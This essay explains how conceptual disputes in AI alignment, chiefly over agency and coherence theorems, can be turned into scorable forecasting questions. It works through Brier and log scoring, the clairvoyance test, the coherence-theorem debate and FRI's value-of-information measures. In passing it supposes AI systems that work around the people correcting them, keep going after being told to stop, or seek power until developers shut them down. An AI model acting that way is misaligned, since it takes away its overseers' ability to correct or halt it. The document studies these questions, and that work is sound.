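# Making conceptual disagreements in AI alignment resolvable through forecasting questions

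## What a forecasting question can settle

A forecasting question is a question about the future with rules for deciding later what the answer was. One example is "Will Brent crude oil top $140 a barrel before May 2022?" People answer with a probability, and when the date arrives someone looks up the price to settle the question, then works out whose probability was closest to the outcome. Weather forecasters were scoring themselves in roughly this way by 1950. Intelligence agencies and hobbyists took up the practice later, and several websites now run large numbers of such questions, many about artificial intelligence.

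People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers and users intend, also disagree about the future, but often in terms that no price or date can settle. Much of the argument is about agency and coherence. A system has agency if it acts in pursuit of goals, so that describing it by its goals helps to predict what it will do. Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices or answers fit together as if they came from one stable set of preferences or beliefs. Someone who would happily swap tea for coffee, coffee for water and water for tea is not fully coherent. Neither is someone who gives the same probability to being paralysed in a car accident within a week and within a year, an example that the psychologist Philip Tetlock used in a seminar on forecasting (Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*). The political scientist Robert Axelrod objected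 at the seminar that such a person might still be a pretty good forecaster, which is fair, because coherence is not the same as accuracy.

Alignment researchers argue about these two notions because the more worrying accounts of advanced AI depend on them. A system that had its own goals and pursued them consistently across situations might work around the people trying to correct it. If capable systems are instead a jumble of loosely connected habits, their failures would look more like industrial accidents, and different safety work would be worth funding.

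### Criteria and scores

A question's resolution criteria are the written rules that determine which outcomes make it resolve Yes, No or to a given value. An adjudicator, who may be a person, a panel, a vote or an AI system, applies them to what happened. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares the criteria to a legal contract because they set the terms on which forecasters agree to be scored. Vague criteria do harm even when everybody acts in good faith. If two people read a question carefully and interpret it in different but reasonable ways, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the average of their forecasts will combine answers to two different questions.

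Metaculus collects probabilities from its users and combines them into a community forecast, with no trading. Manifold is a prediction market that runs mainly on play money, where users write questions and usually resolve their own. Polymarket is a prediction market where traders stake cryptocurrency on outcomes. Kalshi is a federally regulated US exchange where people trade contracts on events for dollars. On a market, the price can be read as a probability. If a share that pays $1 on a Yes sells for 70 cents, traders put the chance of a Yes at about 70%.

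The best-known way to score a probability comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. His worry, in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was that forecasters learn to play whatever system grades them, and end up announcing something other than what they expect. His remedy was to square the gap between the forecast and the outcome. In the version most people use today, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the score for a forecast f with outcome o is

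(f − o)²

with lower scores being better. A forecast of 0.8 therefore costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. (Brier's original formula adds up the gaps for rain and for no rain separately, so it gives exactly double: 0.08 and 1.28.) A forecaster who says 0.5 to everything pays 0.25 every time.

When the penalty is the squared error, forecasters do best by announcing what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p and announces r, their expected penalty is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which equals p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The announcement doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when r equals p. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.16 if they announce 0.8 and 0.20 if they announce 1.

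The score also separates people who disagree. If one person says 0.8 and another says 0.3, their penalties are 0.04 and 0.49 if the answer is Yes, and 0.64 and 0.09 if it is No. A single result proves little, because events with a probability of 0.3 sometimes happen, but luck tends to average out over many questions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013, in which five research programmes competed on their accumulated Brier scores over more than 200 questions, from oil prices to naval clashes in the East China Sea. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, grouped its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams each year. Their scores did not move back towards the average the following year, as they should have if those forecasters had merely been lucky.

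A forecasting question can settle a disagreement only if it is scored. An adjudicator may close a question without scoring it, as Metaculus does when the facts remain unclear or the question turns out to be flawed. If one person forecast 0.8 and another 0.3, neither track record changes, and their disagreement remains unresolved.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts, who help organisations choose under uncertainty, had a check for defective questions long before there were forecasting websites. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) calls it the clairvoyance test. A question passes if a clairvoyant could give the value of the uncertain quantity as a single number without asking for clarification. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* credit the test to Tetlock, but the manual was published decades before his tournaments.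 Ronald Howard, another decision analyst, called it the clarity test and explained in *Decision Analysis* (1988) that people should be sure what they are discussing before they argue over any claim about it.

In Howard's later teaching, the clairvoyant knows every event and every measurable quantity, past and future, but has no judgment. The clairvoyant therefore cannot decide for the questioner what a word ought to mean.

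Metaculus asked, "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?" A clairvoyant who could see the monthly figures in advance would find one below 5% and answer No, which is how Metaculus resolved the question. The government publishes more than one measure of unemployment, but a single line in the resolution criteria can name the right one, and that removes the remaining ambiguity.

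Even a clairvoyant who had seen every product, transcript and internal number of every model in 2030 could not answer "Will AI systems be agents by 2030?" without knowing what counts as an agent, and whether one is enough or most systems must qualify. If a system counts whenever its maker markets it as an agent, the answer is already Yes. A stricter definition might require the system to pursue a goal over several days rather than for a single errand, or require the goal to be the system's own, which would also need defining. The questioner has to make these choices, and someone with a different view of agency would make different ones.

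In its guidelines, Metaculus lists a similar question, "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", among its failing examples and asks how anyone would tell one type of AI goal from another. It advises replacing such questions with several specific ones. For "Will the US decline as a world power?", it suggests asking whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings, whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency, and whether public debt will pass 200% of GDP. Each of these questions passes the test, but a clairvoyant still couldn't say whether the answers together amount to decline.

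### Words, notions and observations

A question can fail the test for different reasons, because people who seem to be having one argument may be having any of three.

Two people who disagree may be disagreeing over words. SmartOrg's textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) describes seminars in which senior executives put numbers on everyday terms such as "likely" and "probably". In any group of moderate size, some people gave ranges for the same word that did not overlap. For example, "unlikely" might mean 20 to 30% to one person and less than 5% to another. The exercise was not rigorous science, by the book's own account, but the result was consistent. Vague words can make people who expect the same thing seem to disagree, and they can also hide a disagreement, as when two executives both say "unlikely" but mean probabilities twenty points apart. Both problems are easy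 to fix by having each side say which number or sense it means. Any disagreement that remains is about something other than the word. Much loose talk about AI "agents" is probably like this, with one speaker meaning software that can use a web browser and another meaning something with purposes.

Disagreement over how to understand a notion is harder to resolve. Here each side knows how the other uses the word but thinks the other has misunderstood the thing itself. Suppose two researchers both expect that an AI system told to stop halfway through a task will carry on in about three trials out of a hundred. One takes those trials as signs of a goal that the system is protecting, while the other attributes them to the many stories in its training data in which a character refuses to quit. Their forecasts for the trials would be identical, so no result could favour either of them. Further questioning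 may turn up another experiment whose result they would predict differently. If it does not, the dispute is purely conceptual and a forecasting question will not settle it, though it can still matter a great deal, for instance to someone deciding whether the system is owed any moral consideration.

Forecasting questions are meant for disagreements about what will be observed. Suppose one researcher had expected the system to carry on in three trials out of a hundred, and the other had expected forty. They could have written down the question "Will it carry on in more than twenty?", each given a probability, run the trials and compared scores, without having to agree on what agency is.

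Real disputes are seldom sorted like this. Tetlock and colleagues complain that psychologists have "lots of wiggle room" over what counts as a fair test, because their theories are bundles of ordinary-language claims and researchers have great freedom in choosing how to measure each notion. Theories about AI agency are much the same. They also list two classic defences that forecasters use when a prediction seems to have failed, which are that the event almost happened and that it will still happen. Agreeing on a threshold and a date beforehand rules out both defences for a given question, but a forecaster can still reply that the question was never a good measure of the notion.

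A forecast can inform a conceptual disagreement without settling it, as one of the article's examples shows. Psychologists have long disagreed over whether general cognitive ability exists. The article suggests that defenders and critics could have agreed, before the intelligence forecasting tournament, to adjust their confidence according to whether scores on Raven's matrices, a standard pattern-completion test, predicted who would forecast well. The scores did predict this, and the article gives the defenders the edge so far. But the two camps had made no such agreement, so critics were not obliged to change their view. Even a critic who had agreed would have conceded only that the test predicts a certain skill. The question of what intelligence is would have remained open, though the result would have slightly narrowed the range of plausible answers.

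### Clean resolution and relevance

A good question for people in such a dispute must resolve cleanly and matter to them. In another session of the same seminar, Tetlock described a trade-off between these requirements, which he called rigour and relevance. Policymakers want to know whether the eurozone is stable, but a tournament can ask only about something like Spanish bond yields, and a sceptic may fairly reply that these reveal very little about the eurozone. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that no single question will do well on both and recommend a mix of questions, some that resolve rigorously but have doubtful relevance and others that are plainly relevant but hard to resolve.

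Tetlock proposes asking clusters of related questions. Nobody can score "Will China become more aggressive?", but forecasters can be scored on questions about clashes around disputed islands, fishing rights, drone sales and defence spending, each of which bears a little on the larger question. Karger and colleagues add that the questions should track the outcome people care about without duplicating one another. The political scientist Margaret Levi, who was at the seminar, objected that each event might have its own local cause and that the whole set might not add up to aggression. Tetlock agreed that it might not, and claimed only that the answers would shift the debate one way or the other.

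A forecasting question can help settle a conceptual disagreement only if the people in the debate accept that the two are connected. Tetlock wanted opposing pundits to nominate the questions themselves and say in advance how much each result would change their views. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues later interviewed AI experts and skilled forecasters to find questions whose answers would change their views on AI risk. Without some such commitment, a question can resolve cleanly and still do little to resolve the disagreement. For example, "Will any company release a product with the word 'agent' in its name before 2030?" would easily pass the clairvoyance test, but the answer wouldn't matter to people arguing about whether AI systems have goals.

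## Sorting the disagreement and getting each side to commit to a prediction

Before two people can write a forecasting question together, they have to find out what sort of disagreement they have. *Verbal Disputes* (2011), by the philosopher David Chalmers, offers a test that catches disagreements over words, and begins with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and some onlookers argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once the onlookers separate the two senses, they have nothing left to argue about, because they agree on how the man and the squirrel moved.

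To test whether a dispute is verbal, Chalmers has both sides try to state their disagreement without the contested word. He calls this the method of elimination. If they can, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word, and they can continue with the new sentence. If they can't, it was probably verbal. For example, people who argue over whether Pluto is a planet will struggle to name any fact about Pluto on which they differ. When the argument is over what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the word with two new ones, one for each side's definition, and asking whether the two sides disagree about either.

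The result depends on who is arguing. If two philosophers dispute whether free will is possible in a deterministic universe, banning the phrase "free will" may reveal that they disagree about whether anyone deserves punishment. Another pair may agree about punishment and everything else, in which case they differed only over the phrase. The test can fail when a word is so basic that no other words can express its meaning. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English, but care is still needed because a real disagreement mistaken for a verbal one could be dropped. As Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over.

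### The argument about coherence theorems

Alignment researchers have argued for years about whether highly capable AI systems will be coherent. The argument starts from expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility acts as if it had given every outcome a number, called a utility, for how much it wants it. It then chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. If it gives a holiday 10 and staying at home 0, a coin flip between the two has an expected utility of 5, so the agent will choose the flip over any option with an expected utility of 4.

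The usual reason for expecting capable agents to behave like this is that agents who don't can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and ten dollars. A trader offers it C in return for A and a dollar, and it accepts. The trader then offers B for C and a dollar, and after that A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts both and is back with A, but has only seven dollars. After six more trades like these, it has A and one dollar.

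Philosophers call this a money pump. No set of utilities fits the agent's preferences, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), adds the condition that the agent knows in advance what it is facing, so surprise can't explain its losses.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, built a general case from examples like this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He calls a strategy dominated if the agent had a strictly better alternative. In one example, Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange, three fewer apples than she started with. She would have avoided this loss by trading apples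 and oranges at a consistent rate, and utilities are in effect such a rate for everything the agent wants.

A similar argument applies to probabilities. If an agent gives heads a 60% chance and tails a 70% chance, it will trade one apple for a promise of 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails, because it values that promise at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. But it will get 0.8 apples either way, so it is certain to lose 0.2 apples.

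Yudkowsky concludes that if people can't see a powerful AI system wasting resources in these ways, they should expect it to look at least approximately like an expected utility maximiser. He doesn't claim to have proved this. In a footnote, he describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and he refers readers to the mathematical literature for the actual theorems.

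Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that every possible agent maximises expected utility in some sense, so the fact that a system does so cannot show that it has goals. Take any agent and write down what it would do in every situation. Then define a utility function that rewards it for doing exactly that:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

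If a utility function gives the highest possible score to whatever an agent does, even a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility. So does the victim of a money pump, if its utility depends on the whole sequence of trades and not just on what it holds at the end.

Shah argued that the mathematics alone can't show that a system will have goals, and that anyone who wants that conclusion needs a further premise about how people will build it. He did not think that this made AI safe. Defenders of the original argument reply that training supplies the premise, because developers mostly reward systems for results and a system that went round in circles would get poor results. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) also argues against Shah, and the "force" in its title is a good word for what is left of the original argument. A theorem can't establish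 how strong the force towards having goals is, and other forces may outweigh it.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to a different step. He found that none of the usually cited theorems shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent's preferences fit some expected utility function exactly when they meet four conditions, but it does not involve dominated strategies. One of the conditions is completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley thinks a sensible agent could fail to meet it.

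Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg probably wouldn't decide the matter, though it would if they were indifferent, as they would be between two pots of ten dollars. Thornley calls this kind of indecision, which a small bonus doesn't settle, a preferential gap. Since a person with such a gap has no preference at each step, they might swap the egg for the album, then give up the album and a dollar to get the same egg back, losing a dollar for nothing.

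But they don't have to make the second swap. Thornley suggests that they follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg, they would refuse the egg minus a dollar. He shows that the rule protects an agent from every money pump that exploits its preferential gaps, and never makes it act against its preferences, as long as the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead. The economists Karni and Vierø quote a passage in which von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves allowed that incomplete preferences might be more realistic.

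One critic of *There are no coherence theorems* called its title plainly wrong, since the theorems exist and concern a kind of coherence. The critic also asked for a realistic example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Another critic argued that an agent following Thornley's rule would behave as if it valued the egg and the album equally, whatever was going on inside it.

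### What is left after the test

Banning the phrase "coherence theorem" would end the dispute over Thornley's title, because he and the critic agree about what von Neumann and Morgenstern proved and differ over what to call it. They still disagree about whether powerful AI systems will have preferential gaps, and they can state that disagreement without the phrase. Thornley himself put the question in much this way when he asked whether sufficiently advanced artificial agents will meet the four conditions.

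Two new terms can replace "coherent". A system is history-coherent if its behaviour fits some utility function over everything that has happened, including its own actions, and outcome-coherent if its behaviour fits one over results, such as how much fruit it ends up with. Shah's construction shows that every system is history-coherent. His critics can accept that, because they want to know whether capable systems will be outcome-coherent. The distinction also explains how Shah can say that every agent maximises some utility function while Thornley says that agents with gaps maximise none. Shah is talking about behaviour and lets the utility function depend on anything, while Thornley is talking about preferences between given options.

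Proofs have already settled some of what remains: the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, Shah's construction and, on Thornley's assumptions, the protection his rule gives. Forecasting questions about these would waste time.

Other parts of the disagreement are conceptual. When a utility function fits a system's behaviour, people can disagree about whether it counts as the system's goal. They can also disagree about whether an agent that follows Thornley's rule still has a gap in its preferences or has in effect formed a preference. Both sides expect the agent to make the same trades, so watching it trade won't settle the question.

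The empirical questions are whether training produces systems that care mainly about outcomes, whether those systems have preferential gaps, and whether they waste resources that a more consistent system would keep. All three are testable. To look for a gap, an experimenter could find two options between which a system has no clear preference, improve one slightly, and see whether the system reliably chooses it. Karni and Vierø have proposed ways to measure how incomplete a person's preferences are, and researchers have begun to measure how consistent language models' choices are.

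### Ngo asks for predictions

An empirical question can't settle a disagreement if neither side will say what it expects. In September 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky held a long written conversation about how dangerous advanced AI would be, and much of it was about expected utility. Ngo was willing to suppose that the idea was deep, but he wanted to know what it had correctly predicted in advance, because people easily overrate a theory that elegantly fits what they already know.

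Yudkowsky answered that this does not happen much, because people have usually already made the same predictions for shallower reasons. He compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy orgasms. He thought no other theory of the mind specifically predicts this, but a sceptic would still dismiss the prediction as common sense.

When Ngo pressed him, Yudkowsky predicted that if developers train a large network until it can solve many novel problems, it will tend to weight outcomes by how much it wants them and possible futures by how likely they are. It will then roughly multiply the two when deciding how to allocate limited resources. Ngo said he was asking for predictions that had already come true. Yudkowsky offered some everyday ones, such as that a person who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it. Ngo remained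 unsatisfied because he expected a deep theory to give insight in unexpected areas.

Yudkowsky's better defence was that there is very little evidence available, because the only two major examples of general problem-solving are natural selection and human beings, and everyone has already seen both. He argued that people who refuse to reason from them will rely on some other theory without admitting it. This is a fair point, but having so little evidence is also a reason to be less confident, and Yudkowsky accepted that he could not speak about AI with the certainty he would have about thermodynamics. He also accepts advance predictions as evidence. In a later discussion with Ngo, he counted the language model GPT-3 as some evidence for a rival view of AI progress, because Dario Amodei, who held that view, had made something like an advance prediction about it.

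Ngo got further by asking Yudkowsky for the least impressive technology that his view strongly ruled out before AI killed everyone. Yudkowsky said that his view mainly ruled out a long period in which such technology spread through the economy. He later added that he would be very pleasantly surprised by five years in which systems that could dramatically increase world GDP were in use for that purpose. Two people could turn that into a forecasting question once they agreed on what counts as a dramatic increase.

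Another of his answers shows how easily softer wording can make a prediction hard to score. He said that he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. Two months later he called this incautious and suggested softer wordings, including that he "would not be the least bit surprised" if it happened. He may well have been right to correct himself, but not being surprised by an event is different from expecting it. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, which is evidence against his original statement but hardly any against the softer one. If he had given a probability, he could have been as cautious as he liked and his prediction could still have been scored.

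### Wentworth's prediction about bacteria

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who joined the discussion in the comments, made the most concrete prediction. Bacteria can often turn a substance A into B and B back into A, which is useful because their surroundings are sometimes rich in A and sometimes in B. If the round trip uses energy, a bacterium that ran both reactions at once would waste energy only to end up with what it started with, like the agent in the money pump. Wentworth predicted that it would suppress one of the reactions.

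He then generalised this to the whole network of reactions. He predicted that, at any given time, an observer will be able to assign values to all the substances in the cell, including the molecules that carry energy, such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

A cell that was short of energy but still ran a reaction and its reverse, losing fuel in the process, would contradict this prediction. Suppose that turning B into A uses one unit of fuel. If the cell does this, A must be worth at least as much as B and the fuel together. If the cell also turns A back into B without recovering the fuel, B must be worth at least as much as A. Both can be true only if the fuel is worth nothing, but fuel is worth something to a cell that is short of energy.

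Wentworth expected occasional exceptions, especially in cells' signalling networks, where burning energy can keep a concentration steady or allow a quick response. He expected few in metabolism. He also sketched a prediction about stores such as fat. The value of a store should be a weighted sum of its values in the environments the organism might face next, with consistent weights that act as probabilities.

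He said these were advance predictions, since he had seen no experimental results either way. Ngo called the example very useful and wanted more like it. Nobody appears to have tested the predictions in the five years since. The simplest version would have been fairly safe, because biochemistry textbooks already described how cells suppress glucose production while breaking glucose down. It would be more impressive if a single set of values fitted a whole metabolic network, but a laboratory would have to measure the rates of many reactions in the same cells under the same conditions to check that.

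Wentworth also said that if the prediction failed, biologists would probably have discovered something interesting, such as a use for the energy that nobody had understood. Another commenter objected that this made the theory sound safe from any result. Wentworth replied with a fallback prediction. If a cell seems to waste energy, biologists should look for a hidden use, and finding nothing new would count very heavily against expected utility theory.

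Some people in the discussion thought that this was the wrong way to judge a deep theory. One said that if they saw an engine that seemed to exceed the thermodynamic limit on efficiency, they would suspect a hidden energy source long before they doubted thermodynamics, though enough such engines might convince them. Yudkowsky argued that Ngo was treating two different kinds of idea alike. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world and could be used to predict an unseen planet, but calculus is mathematics, and it would have been odd to demand that Newton prove its power by producing something valuable with it. It made more sense, he thought, to ask how anyone knew that the planets moved as Newton's equations described.

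This seems right about the mathematics, but it does not support the claim about AI. Whether trained systems behave like expected utility maximisers is an empirical question, like whether planets follow Newton's equations, and the answer could be no. Ngo also could not tell whether, outside a few artificial settings, expected utility was a theory or only a suggestive metaphor, as when someone applies fluid dynamics to the economy because money flows. He asked for predictions because they are hard to derive from a metaphor.

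Since that exchange, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) have made the same complaint about Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three were answering critics who say that the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. They therefore have a stake in the dispute, but that doesn't make the complaint wrong.

Ngo did not commit to much either. When a commenter pointed out that he never said where he thought expected utility theory would fail, he agreed, saying that most theories of this kind are too vague to be wrong. That may be true, but Wentworth's prediction was specific, and Ngo could have put a probability on it.

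### Auxiliary assumptions

Wentworth's difficulty is an old one that philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. A theory rarely predicts an observation by itself. It needs auxiliary assumptions that connect it to the particular case, such as that the cell gets nothing useful from a cycle that burns energy. If the prediction fails, either the theory or one of these assumptions may be wrong, and logic alone isn't enough to tell which.

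A prediction can fail because the theory is wrong or because an assumption used with it is wrong, and astronomers have encountered both. In the 1840s, Uranus was not quite where Newton's theory put it. Some astronomers suspected that there was an unknown planet, worked out where it would have to be, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they looked for another planet closer to the Sun but never found one. That time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit.

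A calculation shows how much an uncertain assumption can protect a theory. Suppose someone gives a theory and its rival a 50% chance each of being true. If the theory and its auxiliary assumption are both true, an experiment has a 90% chance of producing a certain observation. If the assumption is false or the rival is true, the chance is 30%. They run the experiment, and the observation does not appear.

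If the person was certain that the assumption held, the chance of this failure was 0.1 under the theory and 0.7 under the rival. Bayes' rule is to multiply each starting probability by the chance of what happened, and then divide by the total. The theory's new probability is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.05 / 0.40 = 12.5%

If the person thought the assumption as likely to fail as to hold, the theory gave the observation a chance of 0.6, halfway between 0.9 and 0.3. The chance of failure was therefore 0.4, and the new probability is

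(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.20 / 0.55 ≈ 36%

The same failed prediction lowers the person's confidence in their view much less in the second case. This smaller update is legitimate because they really didn't know whether the experiment was a good test. The failure also lowers their confidence in the assumption, from 50% to about 36%.

Someone can check the assumption to update the theory's probability from 36%. If the assumption held, the probability falls to 12.5%, the same as if everyone had been certain of the assumption from the start. If it failed, the probability returns to 50%, because the experiment didn't test the theory. In his fallback prediction, Wentworth promises to make this check and accept the result.

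Deciding what to think of the assumption after seeing the result can bias people towards the theory, even though each step looks reasonable. If the observation had appeared, someone certain of the assumption would have raised their confidence in the theory from 50% to 75%. If they trust the assumption whenever a prediction succeeds and reject it whenever one fails, their confidence will rise to 75% after a success and stay at 50% after a failure, so it can never fall.

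The two sides should agree on the auxiliary assumptions in writing before anyone knows the result, and each person should give a probability for each assumption. For the bacteria, they would name the species and its growth conditions, leave out signalling networks, and say how slow a reaction must be to count as suppressed. Cells are complicated enough that someone can nearly always suggest a purpose for a little wasted energy, so the two sides would also need to agree on how long to search for such purposes and what evidence would show that one is real.

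Yudkowsky's prediction about AI needs the same treatment. He said that a network would weigh outcomes and probabilities in this way once it could solve many novel problems. If a system's choices are inconsistent, a defender can always say the system was not yet capable enough. To prevent that, the two sides would have to agree beforehand on a capability test and a passing score, and the defender would have to accept any system that passed as a fair test of the theory.

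## Checking that the answer would change anyone's mind

Two people who have each committed to a prediction and agreed on their auxiliary assumptions may still have a question that isn't worth posting, because the answer might not change either person's mind. They can check this in an afternoon by asking each other what they would think after a Yes and after a No, instead of waiting until 2030 for the question to resolve.

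The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group that includes Tetlock, has turned this check into a calculation. It begins with the larger question that people care about, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Call that U. A nearer question that might bear on it is a candidate crux, C. Each person says how likely they think U is, how likely C is, and how likely U would be if C happened, which is written P(U | C). The probability of U if C doesn't happen then follows, because a person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by their chances:

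P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

People who expect new evidence to raise their estimate should already have raised it. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a forecaster who noticed this mistake in their own forecast during the study. The forecaster had put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.000001%, then said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance they would change that figure in the next seven years, almost certainly upwards. They realized the figure must be too low and multiplied it by ten.

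### How much one person would learn

Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to C to improve their forecast on U. FRI measures the improvement with the logarithmic score, a rival to Brier's. A forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so someone who said 80% gets log 0.8, or about −0.10 in base 10, if the event occurs. Zero is perfect. If an answer moves a person from probability q to a better-informed probability p, the gain they can expect from the move is

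KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. VOI averages it over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and has found a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the person will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they will rise to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. In base 10, the drop is worth 0.0536 and the rise 0.0025, so

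VOI = 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0127

That figure means little until it has something to stand beside. The most this person could possibly learn is the answer to U itself, which would take them to 100% with probability 0.25 and to 0% with probability 0.75. The expected gain from learning it is

0.25 × log(1/0.25) + 0.75 × log(1/0.75) ≈ 0.244

Dividing the first figure by the second gives the percentage of maximum VOI, which compares the value of the crux with the value of what an infallible oracle could tell them. Here it is about 5.2%. The percentage is low because the answer that could cut someone's estimate by three-quarters has only a one in five chance, and the likelier answer would barely change their estimate.

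The percentage lets us compare people with very different initial probabilities. Someone at 0.1% is already nearly certain, so even the oracle would probably just confirm their view, and raw VOI would make every question look useless to them.

FRI chose logarithms because it thinks a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. With Brier's squared error, the expected improvement is the average squared size of the move, and the maximum is P(U) × (1 − P(U)). The crux in the example scores 4.7% of the maximum on this measure, close to its 5.2% on the log measure. But take a sceptic at 1% who has a 20% chance of moving to 3.37% and otherwise falls to 0.41%. This person's crux scores about 9.5% of the maximum on the log measure and only 1.4% on the squared measure. The choice of measure can therefore affect how a sceptic's best question compares with a worried person's.

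### How much two people would converge

A question can be informative to both sides of a dispute and still leave them as far apart as ever. FRI's second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people. If their probabilities are a and b, their disagreement is

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

which is what each would gain by adopting the other's view if the other were right. VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement they can expect afterwards:

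VOD = D(now) − [w × D(if C) + (1 − w) × D(if not C)]

The weight w, a compromise between their two estimates of C, is the geometric mean of their odds, converted back into a probability. The VOD is positive if they should end up closer together and negative if they should end up further apart. Dividing the VOD by their present disagreement gives a percentage.

In one of FRI's illustrations, a worried forecaster puts AI doom at 60% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. The worried forecaster sees a 99% chance that AI with general human-level ability will arrive, and the sceptic sees a 1% chance. If it arrives, both will put doom at 60%. If it doesn't, the worried forecaster will stay at 60% and the sceptic will fall to 0.4%. Their disagreement is 1.28 now, and would drop to zero if the AI arrives or rise to 1.53 if it doesn't. The compromise between their probabilities of arrival is 50%, so they can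 expect a disagreement of about 0.77, 40% less than now.

The formula implies that if two people agree on how likely C is, its VOD is never above zero, so learning the answer can't be expected to bring them closer together. Suppose both give C a 50% chance. One is at 40% on the larger question and would move to 60% or 20% depending on C, while the other would stay at 10% either way. The gap between them is 30 points now and would become either 50 or 10, which averages to 30. On the log measure, their expected disagreement grows.

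### Seventy-five questions from twenty-four interviews

McCaslin and colleagues used VOI to test whether interviews produce better questions than forecasting websites do. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks, and three superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments), for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for an event that would change this estimate a lot and was at least 10% likely to happen by a date such as 2030. The interviewer repeated the second request for two later dates. The answers formed a "conditional tree", a chain of possible events with a revised estimate at each step. FRI staff wrote precise criteria after the interviews to save the experts' time. This produced 75 questions, some nearly identical.

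Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question. They later spent about twenty minutes rating each of 13 of the interview questions and ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = .10).

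| Question | Source | Average percentage of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI unintentionally kill over a million people by 2050, with a response that does little to prevent a repeat? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections or free movement by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will revenue from deep learning double every two years until 2030? | Interviews | 1.68% |
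| Will developers shut down an expensive AI system by 2050 because it sought power? | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Will OpenAI announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence? | Platforms | 0.28% |
| Will a computer pass the Turing test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet? | Platforms | 0.27% |

Two other platform questions, about AI-made films and about language models playing chess, came out at 0.00%.

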